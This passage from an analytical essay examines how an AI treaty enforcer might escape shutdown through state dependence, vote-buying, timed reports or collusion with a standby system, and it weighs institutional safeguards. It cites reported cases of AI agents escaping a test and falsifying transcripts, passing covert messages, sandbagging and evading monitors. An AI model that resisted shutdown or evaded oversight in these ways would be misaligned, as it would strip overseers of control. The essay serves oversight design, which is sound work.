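| Members | Cost if it continues | Cost if it shuts down | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
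| Four states | 10 each | 4 each | Stop |
| Three states | 10 each | 15 each | Continue |
| All seven | 70 in total | 61 in total | Motion fails, 4 to 3 |

Shutdown would reduce the group's total loss, but the three dependent states block it. The shutdown body therefore isn't vigilant, even though each state is vigilant on its own behalf, voting to stop exactly when stopping is better for it. So the guarantee for a single overseer doesn't apply to the group, however obedient the enforcer is.

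If every state had originally stood to lose 4 points from shutdown, the enforcer would only have had to raise that loss above 10 for three of them. That takes a total increase of just over 18 points, compared with just over 42 to make all seven dependent. An auditor who looked at the average would miss the problem, because states lose an average of 8.7 points from shutdown and 10 from continuing.

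A secret ballot makes bribery more expensive, but it doesn't reduce the influence that comes from dependence. The three states are voting for the result they prefer, so the enforcer doesn't need to know how anyone voted or to keep any promises.

Lowering the threshold to a simple majority would help in this example, since four votes would be enough. But it could also produce the opposite mistake. If the three dependent states each lost 25 points from a shutdown, the total loss would be 91, and the other four states could still impose the shutdown.

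The four states could instead offer compensation. They would gain 24 points in total from shutdown, while each of the three dependent states would lose 5. They need only one more vote, so they could win by offering one dependent state slightly more than 5 points. They could also give all three slightly more than 15 points in total, which would leave no state worse off. But it is difficult to find something suitable to offer. A state that relies on the enforcer to warn it of an attack may not accept money instead, and it would value a promise of shared intelligence only as far as it trusted the states making it.

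For a treaty, caution would have to apply to each state separately. At least five of the seven states should be able to lose the enforcer without falling below their neutral level. Then, if keeping it running put all seven below that level, at least five would vote to shut it down.

### Control of the evidence

Nobody appears to have studied how states might come to depend on an AI enforcer, but its ordinary work suggests several ways. For example, it may hold evidence that no member state has, such as chip records, sensor readings and inspection files.

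Suppose each member has a rival with a secret weapons programme, and loses 20 points if the programme goes undetected. The enforcer would detect it 80 per cent of the time. Without the enforcer, a large state's own satellites and spies would detect it 60 per cent of the time, and a small state's only 5 per cent. Shutdown therefore raises a large state's expected loss by (0.80 − 0.60) × 20 = 4 points and a small state's by (0.80 − 0.05) × 20 = 15. These are the same increases as in the seven-state example, so a treaty with four large members and three small ones could reach that deadlock even if the enforcer treated everyone alike.

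If the small states received the raw evidence and could detect 35 per cent of programmes for themselves, they would each lose 9 points from a shutdown and would vote to stop the biased enforcer. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would give all such evidence to the United States and China, the two states that would probably need it least. Even with access, a small state's analysts might be unable to interpret the evidence without the enforcer's software.

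### The decline of national inspectorates

States that can manage without the enforcer at first may lose that ability. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an organisation can keep legal authority over an AI system and physical access to it, yet find it harder to intervene because the organisation has no workable alternative. A government will question paying for its own inspectors when the enforcer does the same work better, and it may not train successors as experienced staff retire.

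Suppose each large state's own detection rate starts at 60 per cent and falls by 10 percentage points a year. Its loss from a shutdown then rises by 2 points a year, from 4 at the start to 10 after three years and 12 after four. After four years, all four large states would vote with the small ones to keep the enforcer, even though they each lose 10 points by keeping it. This could happen without any change to the treaty's rules or any effort by the enforcer to bring it about.

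Each government would also be tempted to save money by closing its inspectorate and hoping that enough others keep theirs. A state that keeps its inspectorate can still vote independently, but its vote can't stop the enforcer unless four other states are also independent enough to vote the same way. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that such dependence isn't inevitable if people keep independent fallback systems and their own expertise, and test how they would manage a transition.

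States could become much more dependent on the enforcer if they gave it other work. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) warns that people may be unable to shut down an AI system built into power grids, communications and global finance without disrupting civilisation. An enforcer that only monitored weapons would be far easier to do without. If it also blocked payments to violators, it might end up running part of the banking system, and members would then have to replace that service before they could safely switch the enforcer off.

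Heavy reliance on the enforcer is dangerous even if the enforcer has no preference for staying on. Conitzer considers an AI system that wants to shut down, fails for so long that people come to depend on it completely, and then succeeds. A software fault or sabotage could stop a treaty enforcer just as suddenly.

### Fear of a new arms race

Members might also keep a bad enforcer because they expect rivals to break the treaty as soon as the enforcer stops. Suppose a state would lose 10 points by keeping the enforcer and 30 points in a renewed arms race. If it thinks shutdown has an even chance of starting an arms race, its expected loss from shutdown is 15 points. If it puts the chance at one in ten, the expected loss is only 3. It will therefore vote to keep the enforcer whenever it puts the chance above one in three. Three governments that put the chance that high would be enough to block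 shutdown, even if they were mistaken.

For a treaty limiting AI development, the danger of shutting down the enforcer depends partly on how long members would be without one. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about 4 months, and that the fastest planned gigawatt-scale one will take 12. A rival might have time to build a data centre and start a forbidden training run if installing a new enforcer took a year, but not if the rival was starting from nothing and a standby enforcer could take over within weeks.

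Rivals might act before a vote on shutdown. Finke notes that AI developers who expect an agreement to lapse could use its last months to prepare for faster work. A serious debate about shutdown could prompt the same preparations, which other states might take as proof that a race was coming. States also have little practice in ending such arrangements in an orderly way. Finke examined arms control and environmental treaties, including the nuclear non-proliferation and biological weapons treaties, and found that they mostly deal with one state leaving and that none has specific criteria for ending the whole agreement.

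The enforcer would probably be the members' best source of information about how ready their rivals were to race. If a government put the chance of a race at 25 per cent, a few alarming reports could raise its estimate above one in three. Those reports might be accurate, and members would need to hear them. Members could be more confident that the enforcer wasn't exaggerating if they could check its reports against another source.

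### Whether the enforcer meant to become indispensable

An enforcer will be hard to replace if it does excellent work or if it deliberately makes itself so. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, says a system has an instrumental control incentive if it can do better at its goal by influencing something, and uses the broader term "impact incentive" to also cover influence that is only a side effect. If dependence is a side effect of good enforcement, the enforcer would behave the same way even if dependence made no difference to its future.

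Members could test this by running copies of the enforcer in simulations. They could tell some copies that a replacement will take over next year whatever happens, and others that a vote will decide. If only the copies facing a vote withheld evidence from national inspectors, they would probably be trying to create dependence. Members could also tell some copies that shutdown takes four votes instead of five, so blocking it would take four states instead of three. If those copies took on extra work for a fourth state that had no greater need of it, that would be very suspicious. The results would mean less if the copies recognised that they were in a simulation.

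Evidence from the enforcer's real work would be harder to interpret. Suppose that sharing raw evidence would reduce the enforcer's detection rate from 80 to 78 per cent, because violators would learn from leaks, but would raise the small states' own rate from 5 to 35 per cent. Each member would lose 0.4 points while the enforcer ran, but each small state would lose only 8.6 points in a shutdown instead of 15. The enforcer would have a real reason to refuse to share, but members who wanted to keep their vote independent would find it weak. If leaks would instead halve the enforcer's detection rate, even a completely honest enforcer might refuse, so members could learn little about its motives from the refusal.

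Indispensable enforcers could also become common without any system aiming to be indispensable. If states replace only the enforcers that are easy to replace, the ones that last will tend to be those that treaty members can't do without.

A state that would lose 15 points from shutdown votes to keep the enforcer running, whatever made the state dependent. This is a good reason to define caution by results rather than intentions, as Carey and Everitt do. The cause matters more when members try to reduce their dependence. They could ask the enforcer to help train national inspectors if the dependence came from its good work, but they would have to treat that help with suspicion if the enforcer had created the dependence deliberately.

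### The return and retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI's first attempt to withdraw GPT-4o from ChatGPT shows that attached users can affect a decision to shut down a model, even without evidence that the model planned it. GPT-4o had been the default model in ChatGPT for 451 days when OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. At the same time, the company retired several older models from its consumer apps, including GPT-4o (Willison, 2025, *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*).

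Many users objected when OpenAI removed GPT-4o, and some cancelled their subscriptions, according to Ticong's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (2025). The Hans India's *OpenAI Revives GPT-4o After GPT-5 Backlash, Restores Choice for Plus Users* reported that the company reversed the removal for paying customers after one day. On 12 August, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, further announced that all paying users would again have GPT-4o as a standard option, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025). VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* reported that Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

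*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 posts on X with the hashtag #Keep4o from 6 to 14 August. About 13 per cent described practical dependence, such as work routines built around the model, and about 27 per cent described an emotional attachment to it. The posts show that people can depend on a system for needs that a more capable replacement doesn't meet. They were all in English and came from only 381 accounts, so these percentages can't be generalised to all users.

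The way OpenAI removed the model may have added to the anger. Lai found demands about rights and choice in 52 per cent of the 31 posts that used strongly coercive words such as "forced", compared with 15 per cent of posts with little or no such language. The sample is small, and the association doesn't prove that the lack of choice caused the protest. But governments might react similarly if other members suddenly switched off an enforcer they relied on.

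Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, followed the movement for longer, collecting 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Users' reasons for keeping GPT-4o included doubts that its replacements were adequate and that OpenAI had made its decisions reasonably. Wu concludes that users don't necessarily see a newer version of a model as a replacement for the old one. Treaty members could likewise disagree about whether a new enforcer was as good as the old one, even if the new one did better in every technical test.

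OpenAI (2026) later explained that some paying users needed more time to move their work to other models and preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. It used their feedback to change later models. On 29 January 2026, it announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. By then, only 0.1 per cent of users were choosing it each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some of them tried to build their own versions. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that the retirement went ahead on schedule, although developers could still use versions of the model through its programming interface.

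None of these accounts suggests that GPT-4o tried to prevent its own withdrawal. A simpler explanation is that people liked the model, and its training may have favoured replies that people liked. In April 2025, OpenAI reversed an update that had made it too flattering. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites one researcher's warning that a model optimised to respond to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which would make the attachment itself a safety concern. An enforcer trained to satisfy delegations could win the same kind of loyalty even if it never considered a shutdown vote.

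The protest delayed the retirement by about six months but didn't prevent it. OpenAI made the decision alone and could wait until most users had moved to newer models. The remaining users had no vote and were too few to put much commercial pressure on the company. In a shutdown body of seven, three small states with an equally tiny share of the world's population could keep the enforcer running.

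## Rules that could keep the shutdown body independent

If shutting down an enforcer takes five votes out of seven, three states can keep it running, whether it persuaded them, paid them or became indispensable to them. The states drafting the treaty could choose rules that raise the number of supporters the enforcer needs to block a shutdown, or that make supporters harder to win. Every such rule has a drawback, and some of the rules undermine one another.

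### A fixed term that members must renew

Under a renewal rule, the enforcer stops on a set date unless members vote to continue it. In the earlier example, three dependent states blocked the shutdown of a biased enforcer. If renewal required five votes, those three would not be enough and the enforcer would stop. Abstaining would have the same effect as voting against renewal.

Letting any three members order a shutdown would set the same threshold as a renewal rule. But under a renewal rule, the vote happens without anyone having to propose it, so the enforcer can't protect itself by punishing the first member to speak up.

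Votes also become more expensive to buy, though not by much if the enforcer can see how each member votes. With pivotal offers, it would have to make token payments to six members instead of four, which raises the total from 0.4 points to 0.6. If it can see only the result, it would have to promise 10 points each to five members instead of three, which raises the total from 30 points to 50.

The main drawback of the rule is that any three states can end enforcement, even if all three are cheating. An honest minority could also misuse it by refusing to renew unless the others gave it something in return.

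With a fixed date, everyone also knows when influence will count most. Finke warns that anyone who wants to sway the decision to renew an agreement could focus on its expiry. The enforcer could likewise save its arguments for the last few weeks. Members could make this harder by holding the vote on a random date in the final year of the term.

### Expiry and exit in existing treaties

Finke compared how several arms control treaties end, then recommended terms for an agreement to limit AI development:

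| Agreement | Initial term | Extension | How it can end early |
|---|---|---|---|
| START (1991) | 15 years | 5 years | A state may leave at six months' notice |
| New START (2010) | 10 years | Up to 5 years | A state may leave at three months' notice |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 25 years | Indefinite since 1995 | A state may leave after extraordinary events |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Unlimited | None needed | A state may leave after extraordinary events |
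| Washington Naval Treaty | About 14 years | Continues until a state gives notice | One state's notice ends it for all within two years |
| Finke's proposal | 5 years | 2 years | A state may leave at four months' notice after extraordinary events |

In Finke's proposal, a new organisation spends five years working out the conditions under which states could safely relax the limits on AI training. If the members can't agree on those conditions, they choose between extending the agreement for two years and ending it. The proposal was written for training limits, and five years would be a long time to wait for a chance to remove a biased enforcer.

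A renewal rule can disappear if members vote to make the treaty permanent, as members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty did at their one scheduled decision on extending it. An enforcer that won such a vote would never face another renewal decision. A cap on extensions, like the one in New START, prevents this but can also leave states without a treaty. The United States and Russia extended New START shortly before it was due to expire, Russia later suspended its participation, and the treaty has now lapsed.

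A right to leave the treaty protects a state that thinks the enforcer has gained control of the shutdown vote, because the state can leave without anyone else's support. But the right also protects violators. North Korea gave notice of withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993, took it back before it came into effect, and withdrew in 2003, though many members don't recognise its departure. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons keeps a departing state bound while it is in an armed conflict. An enforcement treaty could likewise keep a state bound until any open investigation of it had finished. The enforcer could then stop a critic from leaving by opening an investigation, so investigations would need a deadline.

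Departures also affect later votes. If a critic leaves and shutdown still takes five votes, any two of the remaining six members can block it. Under a five-vote renewal rule, the enforcer needs five supporters however many members remain, so it gains nothing by driving a critic out.

### Secret ballots

A secret ballot stops the enforcer from checking whether a member voted as agreed. In the earlier example, this raises what the enforcer must offer to block a shutdown from 0.4 points to 30. But it also stops citizens from checking how their government voted, so a government that would be afraid to protect an unpopular enforcer openly could do so in secret.

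Which effect is larger depends on how angry the public would be. When each government lost 2 points of support at home for protecting the enforcer, the enforcer could buy four refusals in an open vote for just over 8, so a secret ballot gives better protection. If each government loses more than about 7.4 points, the enforcer has to spend over 30 and an open vote is safer. A democratic government with an attentive press might lose that much support, but one that never faces an election probably wouldn't.

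Secret voting also makes it easier for the enforcer to bribe individual delegates. A government that can't check how its delegate voted can't tell whether the enforcer has promised that delegate a personal reward if the enforcer survives, and such a reward might cost far less than compensating a whole country.

In a body of seven, the enforcer could sometimes work out how members voted from the totals alone. A result of seven to nothing would reveal every vote, so officials should announce only whether the motion passed. Publishing the votes some years later would restore some accountability, but an enforcer that expected to still be running could wait until then to pay members for their votes.

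### Votes for suspended members

If a member can lose its vote because of an accusation, and shutdown requires five votes, an enforcer can defeat a motion with exactly five supporters by accusing one of them. The treaty could prevent this by letting suspended members keep their vote on shutdown while they lose their other rights. Real violators would then vote on the system that caught them, but this is a modest drawback because a guilty state would still need four others to agree with it.

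If renewal requires five votes, the enforcer gains nothing by suspending a critic, because it still needs five supporters. But suspending a state that violates the treaty doesn't protect enforcement either, since a missing vote has the same effect as a vote against renewal.

The treaty could instead bar violators from voting and require two-thirds of the remaining members to renew the enforcer. Suppose four members want to renew it and three don't. With all seven voting, the renewal fails. If one of the three loses its vote, the renewal passes with four out of six. This is the right result if that state was cheating, but if it was an honest critic, the enforcer has stayed in operation by accusing an opponent. No way of counting votes can distinguish these cases, so somebody other than the enforcer has to decide whether the accusation is true.

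Members could also fix the list of voters six months before each vote. The enforcer would have to make its accusations earlier, which would leave time for an inquiry to clear an innocent state. A state caught cheating during those six months would still get to vote once.

### A court or a panel drawn by lot

A court could rule on suspensions and on whether the enforcer had broken its mandate. The enforcer could offer a judge less than it could offer a government, because lighter inspections matter less to someone who doesn't run a country. But a court has few members, and they serve for years, so the enforcer would have time to learn which arguments work on each of them.

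Drawing the panel by lot gives the enforcer much less warning of who will vote. On a permanent court of seven that needs five votes for shutdown, the enforcer has to win over three judges to block a shutdown. If officials instead draw seven people from a pool of 70 on the day of the vote, it has to win over 26 of the 70 to have about an even chance that at least three of those 26 will be on the panel.

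Drawing lots also makes the decision depend partly on luck. If 42 of the 70 want a shutdown, that is 60 per cent of the pool, well short of five-sevenths, but a random panel would still order one about 41 per cent of the time. Panel members would also have little time to study the case, so they might rely on the enforcer's own account of it. AI systems have persuaded members of the public in experiments, and panel members would resemble those people more than diplomats do.

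Powerful states might reject both arrangements. In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the Executive Council judges violations, which leaves the decision with the United States and China. The draft also gives a state 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself, which may be too fast for a court. It might work to have a court decide whether a state or the enforcer had broken the rules, while governments decided whether the treaty still served them.

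### Evidence that the enforcer doesn't control

None of these bodies can judge the enforcer independently if the enforcer supplies all their evidence. The draft treaty provides for several other sources. Member states agree not to interfere with one another's satellites and other means of surveillance. They also agree to protect whistleblowers from retaliation, cancel any contract that forbids them to speak, and offer them asylum. In an enforcement treaty, the same protections could cover engineers who noticed that the enforcer was delaying reports.

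Under the draft, the requesting state and the host state must both approve the inspectors for a surprise inspection, and the host must let them in within 24 hours. Each state can receive at most 20 such inspections a year, while an enforcer could make thousands of findings, so human inspectors could check only a sample. The inspectors would also see military and commercial secrets, which is a serious drawback for governments.

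The enforcer's own records may not be reliable evidence. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes an investigation into AI agents that escaped from a test at OpenAI in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written. The agents had looked for ways to alter or delete those transcripts because they believed a scorer would read them. METR found successful but small-scale falsification in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, and couldn't rule out that it had missed better attempts. A treaty enforcer's records should therefore go straight into storage that member states control and the enforcer can't edit.

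Delegations that use AI systems to check the enforcer should choose systems from a different developer. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports a simulation in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra looked for violations by the closely related GPT-6 Astra. The monitor missed 19 per cent of them when it saw only a log of actions, and 51 per cent when it also saw the other model's full written reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models before release, has warned that models from the same family may share blind spots. But in its account of the test, OpenAI doesn't explain why the monitor did worse or how many records it read, so a shared blind spot is only one possible cause.

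### A standby enforcer and rehearsed shutdowns

States that can't manage without the enforcer will vote to keep it even when it is biased, as the caution condition implies. A standby enforcer, ready to take over at once, would reduce that dependence even if it were much less effective. In the earlier example, each small state stood to lose 15 points from a shutdown and 10 from keeping a biased enforcer that detected 80 per cent of secret weapons programmes. If a standby detected 40 per cent, a small state's loss from a shutdown would fall to (0.80 − 0.40) × 20 = 8 points, and it would vote to stop the biased enforcer. It would vote the same way with any standby that detected more than 30 per cent, because a shutdown would then lose it fewer than 10 points.

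Members would need to know in advance that the handover worked. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), the AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that shutting AI down is harder than it sounds, and that people must build the ability to slow it down before they need it. Treaty members could therefore switch the enforcer off for a few weeks each year and run the standby instead. These rehearsals would show whether any helper programs kept running and would give national inspectors regular practice. Violators might use the time to cheat, so members should keep the dates secret.

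A rehearsal tests the equipment better than it tests the enforcer's willingness to stop. An enforcer that expects to return in three weeks has little reason to resist, and it may also recognise the exercise. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 per cent of runs of one pre-release test.

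Members could make rehearsals more realistic by holding the renewal vote during one. The enforcer would already be off, so it would come back only if five members voted for it. It couldn't send a last-minute warning or hold back a report, and members would have just seen how well they managed without it. But the standby would then have access to the voters, and if it preferred to keep running, it might try to make its temporary role permanent.

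The enforcer and its standby might also agree that the standby would perform badly in rehearsals, so that members would be afraid to do without the enforcer. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours of Advanced AI* reports that OpenAI found a group of AI agents secretly leaving messages for one another in a database during a security test. After researchers removed that channel, the agents found another way to communicate. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that tests of GPT-6 Astra found examples of a model deliberately underperforming in an evaluation.

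Members could check for collusion between the two systems by staging some violations and counting how many each system caught. If the standby caught 70 per cent when tested alone but only 25 per cent in rehearsals, they would have good reason to suspect collusion. Using different developers and keeping the systems on separate networks would make it harder for them to reach an agreement, but the behaviour of the agents in OpenAI's test suggests that separation alone may not be enough.

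### Whether members could detect influence

Members would need fewer of these rules if they could reliably catch the enforcer trying to influence them. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's monitorability as how well people can tell, from its actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Often, another AI model does the monitoring, reading a log of the system's actions, its written reasoning or both, and flagging anything that looks wrong.

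In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several of the properties behind this kind of monitoring are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that some are weakening faster than AISI's researchers had expected. For example, without writing down any working, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes, 凤凰网科技 reports.

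AISI also told models to break out of a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a model can do, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45 per cent of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off.

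Models are also becoming better at controlling their written reasoning. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra followed instructions to change what it wrote in fairly short passages of reasoning 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, Financial Express reports. But a model that is harder to monitor doesn't necessarily behave worse. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra triggered about half as many serious warnings of misbehaviour as Sol. AISI also used explicit instructions to leave things out when it tested written reasoning, and it gives no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use.

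Monitoring still works fairly well when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning. AISI's monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. But some ways of influencing a vote are simple. Publishing a report on Thursday instead of Tuesday takes almost no reasoning and looks like ordinary work in a log. A year-long campaign adapted to seven delegations would take much more planning, so a monitor would have a better chance of finding it.

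The amount of material is another difficulty. Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, describe two ways people can lose control of an AI system that isn't working against them. They may come to trust it too much, or it may make too many decisions for them to check. If an enforcer sent 10,000 innocent messages a month and a monitor wrongly flagged 1 per cent of them, members would have 100 false alarms to investigate every month, and after a year they might stop looking.

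Members could also try to examine what happens inside the enforcer. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of AI models, has shifted from trying to explain them completely to safety work that can be useful within about 18 months. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) cites, as one reason, the concern that models' outputs and written reasoning will reveal less as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Monitors that read internal activity don't depend on what a model writes.

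*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one such tool, which consists of two language models. One turns a snapshot of a model's internal activity into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the snapshot from that description. Training rewards the pair for rebuilding it accurately. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model's internal activity represented the situation as a test but its output didn't mention this.

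The tool might reveal that an enforcer was processing information about a coming vote when it scheduled a report. That would give members a good reason to investigate, but it wouldn't prove lobbying, because an honest enforcer would also have the date of the vote. The tool's training also doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods. Lindsey says the decline in monitorability has made it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read internal activity. Smith's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a similar change of direction by Google DeepMind's interpretability team in 2025. The team found that most existing techniques struggle with large models doing long tasks in complex environments, and an enforcer would be such a model.

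For now, members would do better to write rules that depend less on the enforcer's motives. If the treaty required the enforcer to publish each finding within ten days, and a separate system recorded when the enforcer made it, a late report would be a breach whatever the reason. The enforcer could still slow an investigation before reaching a finding, but that would be harder to do precisely.

Without such a rule, members would have to look for patterns in the timing of reports. Suppose that, over several votes, ten of twelve damaging reports on undecided members came out just after a vote and two just before. If each report was equally likely to fall on either side, a split at least that favourable to the enforcer would happen about 2 per cent of the time. But with one vote a year and two such reports around each, collecting this evidence would take six years.

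### Which rules work together

Secret ballots work well for panels drawn by lot, because the enforcer wouldn't know whom to approach before the vote or who had voted as promised afterward. A court is less suited to secret ballots because it has to publish its reasons if governments are to accept its rulings.

A renewal rule is risky by itself because three violators can use it to end enforcement, and honest members may renew a bad enforcer because they fear having none. A standby largely solves both problems if it takes over whenever a renewal vote fails. Take the earlier example of a secret weapons programme worth 50 points to a state if undetected and −100 if caught. With a standby that detects 70 per cent of such programmes, the programme's expected value is −55, so three violators that forced a change of enforcer would still have no reason to cheat. If enforcement ended and the only remaining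 check was a small rival that could detect 5 per cent, the programme would be worth 42.5.

The treaty would therefore need separate thresholds for replacing the enforcer and for ending enforcement. Any three members could replace the enforcer by refusing to renew it, but ending enforcement would take five votes. Suspended members could then keep their renewal votes at little risk, because three of them could change only which system monitored them. Since suspension would not remove those votes, the enforcer would have no reason to accuse its critics before a renewal vote.

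This arrangement depends on independent inspectors, since members would otherwise struggle to tell whether the new system was better than the old one. It also gives the standby a reason to seek support, because it would need only three states to put it in charge and might find them among the violators by promising to be lenient. Members could weaken that incentive by keeping four standbys from different developers and choosing the successor by lot, so that each had only a one in four chance of benefiting from a failed renewal. They would then have to pay for five systems and check all of them for the same preference for running.
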